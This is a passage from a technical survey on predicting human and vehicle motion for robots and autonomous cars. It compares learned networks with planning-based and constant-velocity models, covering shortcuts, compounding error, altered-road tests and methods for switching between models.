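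The Waymo researchers also tested their models by using them to drive a simulated car. They briefly retrained each model to plan the car's motion along a given route. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 candidate paths, and the software chose one that lay close to the others and made good progress. Some simulated road users followed recorded paths, while others responded to the car. A 30-second scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or less progress than the human driver had.

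Failures became less frequent as training compute increased, following a curve similar to that of the loss. In earlier comparisons, better open-loop scores had not led to better driving, but Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared different designs, whereas they changed only the scale of a single design. Their result is good evidence that scale improves driving as well as prediction. However, driving too slowly counts as a failure just as a collision does, so the total does not measure how much safer the larger models were.

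### Why errors collect in the tail

Training lowers the average loss, on which tail events have almost no effect. Suppose an event occurs in 1 of 10,000 examples and the model's loss on it is ten times the average. If the average is 0.69 per token, the loss on the event is 6.9, which means that the model gave the true movement a probability of only 0.001. The event's share of the total loss is still only about

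$$\frac{10}{10{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

Improving predictions on all the other examples by 1% would lower the total about ten times as much as predicting the event perfectly. The event also seldom affects the parameters, because Waymo's algorithm updates them after each batch of 512 examples and only about one batch in twenty would contain the event.

A very large dataset helps to some extent. A set of 541 million examples would contain about 54,000 of this event, from roughly 6,000 separate segments, which is probably enough to learn from. But an event a thousand times rarer would appear in only about six segments.

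### Shortcuts

A network may also predict common events by learning a shortcut, a pattern that holds in the recordings but has little to do with why people act as they do. Sun and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts braking from brake lights.

The training loss does little to correct a network that predicts braking from brake lights alone. Suppose a driver brakes for four seconds, or eight steps of half a second, and the lights are visible from the second step on. The network predicts seven of the eight steps correctly. It misses the first, which would have given the robot the most time. To predict that step, the network would have to connect braking with its cause, such as a pedestrian close to the kerb. That is harder to learn because drivers do not brake for every pedestrian. Waymo's model doesn't receive brake lights as an input, but a car's falling speed over the last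 second could give the same kind of clue.

### Errors that grow along a prediction

In use, the decoder continues from its own tokens, so a mistake at one step becomes part of the input for the next. Because each token stands for a change in movement, a single wrong token has a lasting effect. If the first token makes the worker move 0.1 metres too far and every later token leaves her movement unchanged, the error grows by 0.1 metres at each step and reaches 2.2 metres after 11 seconds. If every token adds another 0.1 metres to each step's movement in the same direction, the error reaches 25 metres in that time. In practice, some errors cancel out, and Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that coarse tokens also limit the problem by hiding small inaccuracies.

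Researchers call this compounding error. It is worse when the predicted positions drift into situations that never occur in the recordings. A predicted path might lead a pedestrian into a parked car, and no recording shows what anyone does next. Errors can also pass from one road user to another. If the model wrongly predicts that a car will stop, it will probably predict that the car behind stops too.

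A robot limits the errors in its predictions by starting a new one from fresh measurements many times a second. This helps most with predicting the next second or so. A car that must decide now whether to enter a junction still depends on the part of the prediction furthest in the future, where the errors are largest.

### Roads altered to expose a shortcut

In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021), Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues tested whether predictors use the map. They took scenes from Argoverse, a dataset of driving in Pittsburgh and Miami. A predictor receives two seconds of a car's motion and predicts the next three. The researchers bent the road into a single turn, two opposite turns or a series of waves, starting five metres ahead of the car. They did not change the shape of the path the car had already driven.

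They also made sure that a person could have driven each altered road. If the car was going too fast for the sharpest bend, they slowed it to

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$$

where $R$ is the radius of the bend, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tyres and road, which they set to 0.7. For a radius of 20 metres, this gives 11.7 metres per second. For each scene, a search then tried different bends and kept the one that sent the largest part of the predicted path off the road.

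| Predictor | Scenes with an off-road prediction, original roads | Same, altered roads |
|---|---|---|
| DATF (learned) | 2% | 82% |
| WIMP (learned) | 1% | 63% |
| LaneGCN (learned) | 1% | 66% |
| Lane-following rule (hand-built) | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows the number of scenes in which the search found at least one bend that made the prediction fail, which is not the failure rate on an average bend. Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar real roads, and found places where LaneGCN again predicted that a car would leave the road. They gave examples but did not estimate how common such places are.

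Their explanation is that the network can take a shortcut. In most recordings, a car's past motion contains enough information to predict the next three seconds. A car in the middle of a bend is already turning, and a car on a straight road usually carries on. A network can therefore score well by extending the past motion and making little use of the map. In the altered scenes, the bend begins before the car's motion shows any sign of it. The lane-following rule still works there because its designers made it follow the centre of the lane, although this doesn't show how well it predicts speed or lane changes.

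A later experiment suggests that the explanation is incomplete. In *Stay on Track*, Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) trained LaneGCN without past motion, so it had no earlier path to extend. On roads with two opposite turns, it still assigned 69% of its probability to paths that left the road, compared with 64% for the normal version. The network had apparently not learned to use the map well enough for unfamiliar roads, even with little other information.

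### Repairs to the training and the coordinates

The most direct remedy is to add altered roads to the training data. When Bahari and colleagues did this, the share of scenes in which the search could make LaneGCN wrong in this way fell from 66% to 46%, and its accuracy on the original roads stayed the same. But the test used the same types of bend as the added training data.

Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, changed the loss instead. Networks that predict several paths often learn only from the path closest to the recording. The other paths receive no correction, even if they run across a pavement. The researchers therefore added a penalty that applies to every path:

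$$L_{\text{off-road}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\left(\phi(y_t^i) + m,\; 0\right)$$

$M$ is the number of predicted paths, and $y_t^i$ is the position on path $i$ at time $t$. φ is the distance to the edge of the drivable area, counted as negative for points inside the area, and $m$ is a safety margin. With a margin of half a metre, a point two metres off the road adds 2.5 to the sum, while a point two metres inside the edge adds nothing.

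Rahimi and Alahi tested an off-road penalty with two networks on two datasets, along with penalties for driving against the traffic and for predicting too little variety. They report that off-road error fell by an average of 47% on original roads and 37% on altered ones. These averages appear to use the best version for each network and dataset. With the off-road penalty alone, their figures give average reductions of 44% and 30%.

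The penalty did not close the gap between familiar and altered roads. On the nuScenes dataset, it reduced the off-road error of Wayformer, one of the two networks, from 8.89 to 7.41 on altered roads, still nearly five times its error of 1.58 on the original roads. The penalty acts only during training, so nothing forces the network to stay on a road unlike those it trained on.

Hallgarten and colleagues added a wrapper, a layer of software around an existing predictor. It describes each position by its distance along the centre line of a lane and its distance to the side of that line. In these coordinates, a car that follows a bend moves in a straight line, so extending its past motion keeps the predicted car in its lane instead of sending it off the road, as it did before. Where lanes divide, the wrapper runs the predictor once for each possible lane and combines the results.

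On roads with two opposite turns, the wrapper cut LaneGCN's probability of leaving the road from 63.9% to 3.5%. But it raised the average error of the best of six paths on the original roads from 0.65 to 0.74 metres. Most of the remaining off-road predictions came from special cases in how the software chose lanes. For example, if a car had just passed a fork, the software could assign it to one branch and overlook the other.

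Staying on the road is also a weak test of a prediction. The path that the model rated most likely ended more than 2 metres from the expected position in 70% to 88% of the altered scenes, depending on the predictor and the type of bend, compared with 54% to 60% on the original roads. The comparison is rough because nobody drove the altered roads, so the researchers had to bend the recorded paths to obtain the expected positions.

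The wrapper contains the assumption that vehicles tend to follow lanes, which makes the learned model partly hand-built. A worker crossing a factory hall has no lane to follow, so the wrapper does not help predict her path.

### Training aimed at rare cases

A more general approach is to give rare examples more influence, whatever makes them rare. The simplest way is resampling, in which the algorithm uses them more often. In a comparison in *SAIL* on recordings of pedestrians, resampling lowered one predictor's final error on the hardest 1% of cases from 2.54 to 2.17 metres, but raised it on ordinary cases from 0.26 to 0.41 metres.

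SAIL is designed to avoid this trade-off. It rates each example by how badly a predictor does on it, how soon the road users would collide, and how abruptly the vehicle moves. It then sorts the network's internal representations of the examples into groups. Training moves representations in the same group closer together and different groups further apart, with extra weight on representations that still differ from the rest of their group. This should keep the representations of rare manoeuvres distinct from those of common ones.

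On the hardest 1% of cases in nuScenes, SAIL had a final error of 1.58 metres, compared with 2.22 metres for the next-best method. This was still more than eight times its final error on ordinary cases, which was 0.19 metres. Its average error on ordinary cases was 0.16 metres, slightly worse than the best earlier method's 0.14. All these figures are for predictions only two seconds ahead and count only the best of 25 predicted paths, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the model's most probable path was.

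The hardest cases were mostly different from the most dangerous ones. For the 1% of cases with the highest collision risk, SAIL's final error two seconds ahead was 0.40 metres, about a quarter of its error on the hardest 1%. Its advantage over an earlier predictor was also smaller in these high-risk cases, with an error six seconds ahead of 1.50 metres compared with 1.65. Events in the hardest 1% may still be fairly common, so an improvement averaged over them may not extend to events that occur once in 10,000 examples.

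### Robot arms beside people

Learned behaviour for robot arms shows some of the same problems. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents 164 hours of recordings of two remotely operated robot arms working at a table with a person. The 10,563 episodes cover 60 tasks, such as handing over a duster or sorting waste into shared bins. The researchers used them to train networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. These networks contain no separate human model, so whatever they have learned about people appears only in how the arms move.

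The trained robot's behaviour depended heavily on what the operators did in the recordings. In an early version of the waste-sorting task, the operators stopped the arms when the person reached in, and the trained robot often hit the person. After the researchers told the operators to pull the arms back, the robot learned to retreat.

The researchers also found that the robot had learned a shortcut. In some tasks, it had to wait for the person to point at an object. In the first recordings, the person always pointed immediately after the instruction, and the trained robot began to move before it had received the gesture. The researchers then varied the wait at random, up to 30 seconds, and the retrained robot waited for the gesture even when it came four minutes later. The new recordings removed the shortcut only because the researchers had noticed it and knew which part of the situation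 to vary.

In two tasks where a person and the robot worked side by side, the better of two networks retreated in all 92 conflicts counted, and the other retreated in about 93% of 110. Ninety-two conflicts are too few to rule out rare failures. When two people sorted waste together, the better network avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Two collisions are weak evidence that the rate is higher with two people, but both happened when the people moved at the same time, which the recordings never show because each contains only one person.

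Other changes mattered less for safety. Across six tasks, unfamiliar clothing reduced the better network's success rate from 76% to 65%, and people with unfamiliar builds reduced it to 64%. Most of the additional failures were in handling objects, but the robot also misread more pointing gestures from people with unfamiliar builds. All the recordings come from one site and ten people, so results in another workplace could be worse.

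### Whether scale will fix the rare cases

Baniodeh and colleagues consider more data and computing power important for improving predictions across a wide variety of driving, including rare situations. Their results give some support for this view, since the loss was still falling at the largest amount of computing power they used, and the need for so many examples per parameter suggests that networks are trained on too little uncommon behaviour. As the loss on common driving approaches its minimum, rare events also make up a larger share of the remaining room for improvement.

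The extra data might be cheap to collect. The Waymo researchers trained models only on the movements of surrounding road users, then tested them on the Waymo car itself. Ten miles of this observed driving were about as useful for training as two to three miles of recordings that included the car's own driving. All of the data came from Waymo's sensors, however, so recordings from other sources may be less useful.

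In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Anca Dragan, a robotics professor at Berkeley who also advised Waymo, argued against modelling people from data alone. She said "there's too many policies out there that fit the data" (a policy is a rule that links each situation to an action), and the one that training finds may fail badly in other situations. She proposed adding assumptions, such as that people have intentions. Planning-based predictors do this.

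The altered roads illustrate her point. A policy that extends a car's past motion and a policy that follows the road make similar predictions on most recordings. Only scenes in which their predictions differ, such as the moments just before a car enters a bend, can distinguish the two, so adding more recordings of the same sort would not help.

A larger dataset contains more such scenes, and the two positions differ on how much this helps. A big enough network with enough computing power may learn from scenes that are uncommon but recorded. Even a larger network has no examples to learn from when nobody has recorded the scene, as with the two people who reached in together in the HABIT test, so its predictions there depend on the assumptions built into it or on luck.

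The altered-road tests do not show whether a network trained on far more data would use the map properly. The Argoverse training set has about 206,000 scenes, while Waymo's has 541 million examples, more than 2,000 times as many, and may include enough bends for a network to learn this. The gains in SAIL and HABIT came from deliberate changes to the training or the recordings, so they are stronger evidence for selecting data carefully than for collecting more of it.

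Plotting the loss on rare events against computing power would test the two positions more directly. Baniodeh and colleagues give separate curves for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, but none for rare events.

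## Comparing prediction errors and switching between the models

To choose between a learned and a hand-built model, designers need to know how much accuracy the learned one gains in familiar conditions and loses in changed ones. Researchers can measure this by having both models predict the same people's behaviour. A robot can also have both models and switch between them if its software can detect when to do so.

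### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both models should receive the same inputs and predict the same period. If only the network receives the map, the test partly measures how useful the map is. Both should also predict the same number of paths, because extra paths lower minADE.

Researchers need at least two test sets. One should resemble the training data, such as new recordings from the same junctions. The other should deliberately differ from it, such as by using a different road layout or a noisier sensor. Public competitions usually provide only the first kind. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) note that even secret test recordings share their sensors, map format, locations and selection of scenes with the training data.

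Using a second dataset as the changed test set takes some preparation. The Waymo Open Motion dataset has 1.1 seconds of past movement and 8 seconds to predict, while Argoverse 2 has 5 seconds of past movement and 6 seconds to predict. Yao and colleagues therefore used 5 seconds of history and 4.1 seconds of prediction for both, and removed map details that only one dataset contained. Wang and colleagues write that such differences make tests across datasets largely infeasible, and that most teams select the data in their own way. As a result, errors from different papers are seldom comparable.

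A low average error can hide a few dangerous errors, so researchers should also report the worst ones, for instance as the mean of the worst 1%. They can also report the miss rate, often defined as the share of predictions that end more than 2 metres from the person's actual position.

### A network and a planning-based predictor on the same drivers

Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on INTERACTION, a dataset of real driving in places where vehicles have to negotiate with one another, such as roundabouts. Each example covered 40 time steps, and the predictors used the first 10 to predict the other 30.

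The learned model was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a track one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. It summarised each nearby vehicle's track and combined the summaries, so that its prediction could reflect what the neighbours were doing. For each future step, it predicted the most likely position and a spread around it.

The planning-based predictor was the weighted-cost model described earlier, with weights from inverse reinforcement learning. One of its features was the distance to a short-term goal, which was the next stop sign if the car could reach it within the predicted period, and otherwise the point the car would reach at the speed limit. Because a driver's best path depends on the other cars, the software predicted the most distant vehicle first, assuming that it kept its speed, and then each nearer vehicle in turn, ending with the vehicle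 of interest.

Both predictors also received each car's reference path, including the exit it would take, so the study left out the problem of working out where a driver is heading.

The researchers changed the conditions in three experiments. In the first, they trained both predictors on 1,948 examples of cars leaving a roundabout by a single lane, then tested them on cars using all the exits. In the second, they trained on 39,764 examples covering all the exits and tested on other maps. In the third, they trained on all the maps and added random noise to the observed positions during testing. The noise had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it shifted each track and made it uneven.

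The table gives the ADE in metres:

| Change | Network, familiar data | Network, changed data | Planning-based, familiar data | Planning-based, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 0.53 | 2.96 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Noisy positions | 0.36 | 7.09 | 0.82 | 1.04 |

On familiar data, the network's error was 27% to 57% lower than the planning-based predictor's. On changed data, it was 1.6 to 6.8 times the planning-based predictor's. The network's error grew about fivefold with new exits or maps and twentyfold with noise, while the planning-based predictor's error grew by at most 30%.

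### How each predictor failed

In many of its errors on familiar data, the network predicted that cars would keep going when they had stopped or slowed down for a stop sign or a queue. These situations were fairly rare in the recordings. The planning-based predictor handled them well because its cost function already covered stop signs and collisions.

With new exits, the network sometimes predicted a sharp turn towards the one exit it had seen in training, even though its input contained the correct route. It also predicted paths through obstacles. On new maps and with noise, its predicted paths again left the route or the road.

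The planning-based predictor's errors on familiar data came mostly from wrong reference paths and missing features. Noise gave it a wrong starting speed and direction. In one case it predicted that a car would move much more slowly than it did, but still on a sensible path.

Part of this stability came from the set-up. The planning-based predictor had to follow the reference path, so when that path was correct it could not choose the wrong exit. On a real robot, the software would have to infer the exit and would sometimes be wrong. The network was also at a disadvantage in the first experiment, since 1,948 examples are very few for a neural network. But even with 20 times as many examples, its error more than quadrupled on new maps.

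### Four ways to decide when to switch

Sun and colleagues wanted to use the network by default and the planning-based predictor whenever the network was likely to be badly wrong:

$$f_\sigma = \begin{cases} f_{\text{network}} & \text{if } \sigma = 0 \\ f_{\text{planning}} & \text{if } \sigma = 1 \end{cases}$$

Here σ is the output of a detector that flags a likely failure. They built four detectors.

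**Ensemble disagreement.** The researchers trained five networks with the same structure on the same data, but with different random starting parameters and a different order of examples. The detector compares the end points of each network's most probable path and switches models if their variance along either axis exceeds a threshold. The idea is that the networks' predictions should differ in situations where the training data did not determine a single answer.

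One detector uses the discriminator from a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network produces imitation data and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell it from real data. Here the data were the past movements of vehicles. The detector switches models when the discriminator classifies a vehicle's past movements as unlike the real training examples. It does not check the road layout, because realistic scenes are difficult to generate.

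A classifier network receives the scene, the past movements and the main network's prediction, and estimates whether that prediction is bad. The researchers trained it on the main network's predictions for the training data, and counted a prediction as bad if its ADE was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

**Watching the actual person.** The robot makes a prediction, observes what the driver does over the next $m$ steps, and switches if the observed path was too improbable under the prediction. For a network that gives only a path, the probability can depend on the distance between the predicted path $\hat{\xi}$ and the observed path $\xi$:

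$$P(\xi \mid \hat{\xi}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\lVert \hat{\xi} - \xi\rVert\right)$$

This resembles the estimation of model confidence from a person's movements. Sun and colleagues tried it with 5 steps and with 30.

The next table shows the detectors' results on the changed data. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a detector correctly predicted whether the network's error would be high. Error is the ADE of the combined predictor.

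| Method | New exits | New maps | Noisy positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 2.96 m | 1.69 m | 7.09 m |
| Planning-based only | 0.80 m | 1.06 m | 1.04 m |
| Ensemble | 83%, 1.27 m | 82%, 0.94 m | 82%, 2.27 m |
| GAN discriminator | 85%, 0.91 m | not reported | 87%, 1.46 m |
| Classifier | 85%, 0.68 m | 93%, 0.74 m | 99%, 1.06 m |
| Watching for 5 steps | 89%, 0.82 m | 85%, 0.85 m | 95%, 1.52 m |
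| Watching for 30 steps | 100%, 0.62 m | 100%, 0.64 m | 100%, 0.90 m |

Watching for 30 steps gave perfect accuracy because the whole predicted period had passed by then. A robot could not use the result in time, but the figures show roughly what perfect switching could achieve. Watching for 5 steps is more practical, although the robot still relies on a bad prediction for a sixth of the period. The other three detectors produce a result before the driver has moved.

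Accuracy is a poor guide to the resulting error. With new exits, the ensemble and the classifier differed by only two percentage points in accuracy, but the ensemble's error was almost twice as high. Missing a half-metre error lowers accuracy as much as missing a ten-metre one, and the ensemble missed some of the large errors.

Every detector greatly improved on the network alone. Using the planning-based predictor all the time is a stricter baseline. Switching with the classifier beat it with new exits and new maps, and roughly matched it with noise. Switching with the ensemble beat it only on new maps. On familiar data, the combined error with the classifier stayed within about 0.01 metres of the network's in all three experiments.

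### Why the ensemble agreed and the classifier worked

Many different rules can fit the same recordings, so in theory five networks could each learn a different one. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm prevented this because it tends to reach similar solutions whatever the starting parameters. If all five networks learn to turn towards the only exit in the training data, their predicted paths end close together, the variance is low and the detector does not switch models. Networks with different structures or different training data might disagree more often. The researchers tried several measures of disagreement and found that the results depended heavily on which one they used.

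The GAN discriminator had no information about the road ahead, and it missed many cases because the vehicles' past movements looked normal. A car approaching an unfamiliar exit may have driven just like the cars in the training data up to that point.

The classifier was trained only on familiar data, but that data contained enough failures to learn from. A predicted path that leaves the road or runs past a stop sign is usually wrong, even at a new exit or on a new map. The classifier could detect such paths without having to detect that the situation was new.

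Checking a predicted path for visible faults will miss wrong predictions that look reasonable. For example, if the network predicts that the worker in the factory hall will walk smoothly to the door, but the worker turns to the workbench, the predicted path contains no visible fault. Such errors were probably less common in the study than they would be in practice, because the predictors knew each driver's route. Sun and colleagues recommend always watching the actual person as a final safeguard, together with a faster detector.

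In *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) developed the classifier idea with larger networks. They used MTR and Wayformer, two transformers that predict vehicle motion, with constant velocity as the fallback. Their switch scores every prediction. They trained it on pairs of predictions for the same vehicle, one from the transformer and one from constant velocity, so that it learned to score the more accurate one higher. They took the transformer's predictions from the beginning of its own training, when many were poor, which gave the switch many more failures to learn from than a fully trained transformer would produce.

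They tested it by training on one dataset and predicting eight seconds ahead on another. The figures are minADE in metres, with the transformer allowed six paths:

| Predictor | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse | Trained on Argoverse, tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity (no training) | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switch based on the disagreement of three MTR networks | 4.19 | 6.15 |
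| Learned switch | 3.05 | 4.41 |

The learned switch had a lower error than either of its predictors in each direction. Switching on disagreement gave an error between those of the two predictors, so always using the stronger one would have been better. This agrees with the weakness Sun and colleagues found in ensembles. When MTR was trained and tested on the same dataset, its error was 0.41 metres on Argoverse and 0.75 metres on Waymo, so even the learned switch recovered only part of the accuracy lost by changing datasets.

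### Constant velocity against networks on pedestrian data

An even simpler hand-built model, which assumes that a person keeps walking at a constant velocity, once matched the best networks on the familiar ETH and UCY benchmarks. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared the models on these two datasets, with 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes. The models received 3.2 seconds of a person's movement and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The researchers tested the networks on each scene after training them on the other four. The constant velocity model needed no training and used only the person's last two positions.

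It had a mean ADE of 0.39 metres, compared with 0.44 for RED, the best network that gave a single path. A plain LSTM had an error of 0.99 metres. The results for each scene show where the advantage came from:

| Scene | Constant velocity | RED |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-Uni | 0.58 m | 0.60 m |
| Hotel | 0.27 m | 0.47 m |
| Zara1 | 0.34 m | 0.34 m |
| Zara2 | 0.31 m | 0.31 m |
| UCY-Uni | 0.46 m | 0.47 m |

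Outside the Hotel scene, the two models had almost equal errors. Schöller and colleagues attribute the difference at Hotel to the layout of the scenes. Most people there walk up and down the image, whereas in the other four scenes most walk across it. A network trained on those four learns to expect movement across the image, even though its input contains no map. When they trained RED on changes in position instead of absolute positions, and rotated the training paths at random, its error at Hotel fell to 0.30 metres and its mean error to 0.41. This removed most of constant velocity's advantage, though it remained slightly more accurate.

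Another part of their explanation is that older movements add little information. The most recent step accounted for 80% of the influence on RED's predictions. When the researchers retrained RED with only the most recent step as input, its mean error went from 0.41 to 0.40 metres.

Information about other people did not help either. RED's error rose to 0.45 metres with the past positions of the 12 nearest neighbours, and was 0.44 with their true future positions, which no robot could know. Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions are either too complex to predict or have little effect on the average path. Interactions could still have a large effect in the few cases where two people are about to collide. The networks may also have been unable to use the information. One of them predicted a path straight into a group of standing people, even though it had received their future positions.

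The study also shows how much a score can depend on the number of attempts. Some networks produced 20 paths, and only the best one counted. To match them, the researchers gave the constant-velocity model 20 attempts by turning its direction at random, with a standard deviation of 25°. Its error fell from 0.39 to 0.28 metres, below the 0.32 of the best network with 20 attempts. The random turns spread the guesses out, which made one of them more likely to land close to the true path, but added no information about the pedestrians.

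### Results with newer networks

Sun et al. and Schöller et al. used small networks that are now old. Newer networks have a clearer advantage on familiar data. They still lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, but how much varies widely between studies.

For pedestrians, constant velocity remained hard to beat for several years when each model could give only one path. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) repeated the ETH/UCY comparison with single paths and found constant velocity a good approximation in most cases, though it missed some common behaviour. On recordings from a real self-driving car, *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) found no network that beat it with a single path, but hardware and software limits kept many promising networks out of the test. *Snapshot*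 (2024) reports a modest gain for networks on pedestrians in Argoverse 2. The best network, which the paper introduced, had an ADE of 0.61 metres, compared with 0.72 for constant velocity.

With 20 attempts, the gap between learned and hand-built models on familiar data is now large. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists an error on ETH/UCY of 0.20 metres for MoFlow, a network from 2025, and 0.47 metres for constant velocity with random variations. Schöller and colleagues measured 0.28 metres for the same kind of rule on the same scenes, but they also kept some shorter recordings, which are easier to predict, and this may explain part of the difference.

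Zhao and colleagues then took networks trained on ETH/UCY and tested them on the Stanford Drone Dataset. In one of the training splits, constant velocity with random variations had an error of 16.3 pixels. MoFlow did slightly worse, at 17.3, so it lost its advantage under the changed conditions. EigenTrajectory, another recent network, kept its advantage with an error of 14.5, while the older Trajectron++ had an error of 46.8.

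The most accurate predictor in that test was a set of rules that an engineer can read like a hand-built model, although no person wrote them. Zhao and colleagues had a large language model write short prediction programs, test them on recordings, and combine and revise the best ones. One program continues the person's recent average velocity with some noise. It also adds curved paths, a rule for avoiding neighbours, and a cautious path on which the person slows down. The programs had a mean error of 12.6 pixels on the unfamiliar data. On ETH/UCY their error was 0.35 metres, much higher than MoFlow's.

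Yao and colleagues ran the most carefully matched comparison for vehicles, testing QCNet, a network with 7.6 million parameters, against their own network EP, which has 0.35 million. EP represents each path as a polynomial, a smooth curve with a few adjustable numbers, so it cannot predict jagged motion. After training on Waymo data, the two had similar errors on familiar scenes, with a minADE over six paths of 0.34 metres for QCNet and 0.36 for EP. On Argoverse 2, QCNet's error doubled to 0.70 metres, while EP's rose by 70% to 0.61. Memory limits forced the researchers to simplify the scenes they gave QCNet, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

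Networks trained on the larger Waymo set (472,000 examples) generally lost at least as much accuracy when tested on the other dataset as those trained on Argoverse 2 (200,000 examples). The difference was large for EP, whose single-path error did not grow when it moved from Argoverse 2 to Waymo but grew by 78% in the opposite direction. Yao and colleagues suggest that the Waymo examples had become too easy, because the longer history may already have included the difficult manoeuvre. Waymo's cleaner measurements may also have made the networks less accurate on noisy data. The study tested only five seconds of history and two datasets, so it is not evidence against larger training sets in general, but here the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

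Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, obtained much better results from transformers than Li and colleagues had. They trained on a tenth of the Waymo data and tested on nuPlan, a dataset from other cities. Wayformer's minADE was 0.75 metres and MTR's was 0.79, both over six paths. Li and colleagues' switching method had an error of 3.12 metres. Zong and colleagues suggest that the method struggled to choose the right predictor, and that constant velocity is a poor fallback on curves. The same network had an error of 0.8 metres in their study and nearly 7 in Li and colleagues'. The studies used different test data and periods, but this is still a very large difference, and the way each team converted its data may have contributed.

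Models with low average errors still made many poor predictions. When Zong and colleagues trained models on data from Pittsburgh and tested them on Boston and Singapore, Wayformer's average error was 1.04 metres, but in 47% of cases all six of its predicted paths ended more than 2 metres from the true position. Their own network, which includes equations for how a car's position and heading change with its speed and steering, had an average error of 0.90 metres and missed in this way in 40% of cases. Without the equations, its error was about 0.16 metres higher.

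How well a network transfers also depends on the datasets. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) compared 24 datasets and found that a measure of their similarity correlated strongly with how well models trained on one dataset predicted another. Designers could use such a measure to estimate the risk before deploying a network in a new place.

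Networks have the clearest advantage when motion changes direction or predictions extend further ahead. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) reports that a learned model beat three versions of a constant-velocity model at every period tested, up to 10 seconds. In *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2026), a transformer predicted the motion of an object carried by two partners. It predicted rotation better than a rule that continues the current motion, but the two had similar errors for straight-line movement.

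The studies by Li, Yao, Zong and Zhao and their colleagues show that constant velocity is often too crude to replace a current network, even in a new city. None of them included a planning-based predictor with fitted costs, like the one that stayed stable in the study by Sun and colleagues, so they do not show how such a network would compare with it.

### Switching to save computation

A robot may also switch models because the best one is too slow to use all the time. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated car three hand-built models of another driver. The simplest assumed that she keeps a constant velocity. The next assumed that she plans the best path for herself and expects the robot to keep its speed. The most detailed assumed that she responds to whatever the robot does, so the software had to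 work out her response to each plan it considered. Planning took about twice as long with the middle model as with the simplest, and about four times as long with the most detailed.

The software switches from model $M_1$ to model $M_2$ if this quantity is positive:

$$\Delta = \hat{r}(M_2) - r(M_1) - \lambda\left(T(M_2) - T(M_1)\right)$$

The reward $r$ measures how well the robot drives over the next step, $T$ is the planning time, and λ sets how much that time counts against the reward. If the planning times are 1 and 4 units and λ is 0.1, the more detailed model is worth using only if it improves the reward by more than 0.3.

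To save computation, the software estimates the reward of using $M_2$ without computing a full plan with it. It starts from the current plan and estimates how a better prediction would change the robot's next action, and how much reward that change would bring. When it considers the most detailed model, it uses the driver's last observed action in place of a prediction that would take a lot of computation. It can switch straight to that model in an emergency, but it switches back to simpler models one at a time.

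Under this rule, the software considers both whether a prediction is wrong and whether a better one would change the robot's plan. If the other car is about to turn off the road and cannot affect the robot, a better prediction would not change the plan, so the software keeps the faster model. Before a narrow gap, a small difference in the prediction may justify the slower model's extra computing time.

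Sripathy and colleagues tested the method with a simulated driver in three scenarios, each with 30 starting positions. The cars had to pass through a bottleneck one at a time, or the robot had to merge into a tight gap or make room for the other driver. With a low λ, the reward came close to that of the best model while using much less computation. With a high λ, the software saved more computing time but switched models later and got a lower reward.

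The estimate covers only one step ahead, so the software could underestimate the benefit of making room for the other driver. That benefit came later, when she moved into the space. The researchers had to set λ as low as 0.01 in that scenario, compared with 0.4 for the cautious setting at the bottleneck. A designer would need to find a value that works across all the situations a real car encounters. The software also relies on the driver's last action, so it may not switch up until she has begun to do something unexpected.

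## Comparing how the robot behaves with each model

A more accurate prediction helps a robot only if it improves the robot's motion. Researchers can test this by running the same planner with different models of human behaviour and comparing collisions, delays and people's reactions. In some of these tests, the robot performed better with the model that had the larger prediction error.

### Equal errors with different consequences

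Suppose the worker in the factory hall is again 4.2 metres from the strip of floor that the robot is about to cross. She walks at 1.4 metres per second, but the human model predicts half that speed. Its errors after one, two and three seconds are 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1 metres, so the ADE is 1.4 metres. The model places her 2.1 metres short of the strip after three seconds, so the planner sends the robot across at that moment. She has reached the strip by then, and the robot hits her.

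A second worker is walking away from the robot at the far end of the hall, and the model again predicts half his actual speed. The ADE is again 1.4 metres, but the robot would have chosen the same motion with a perfect prediction. Sun and colleagues measured prediction errors on new roads, but no robot acted on those predictions, so it is unknown whether the errors would have changed a robot's motion.

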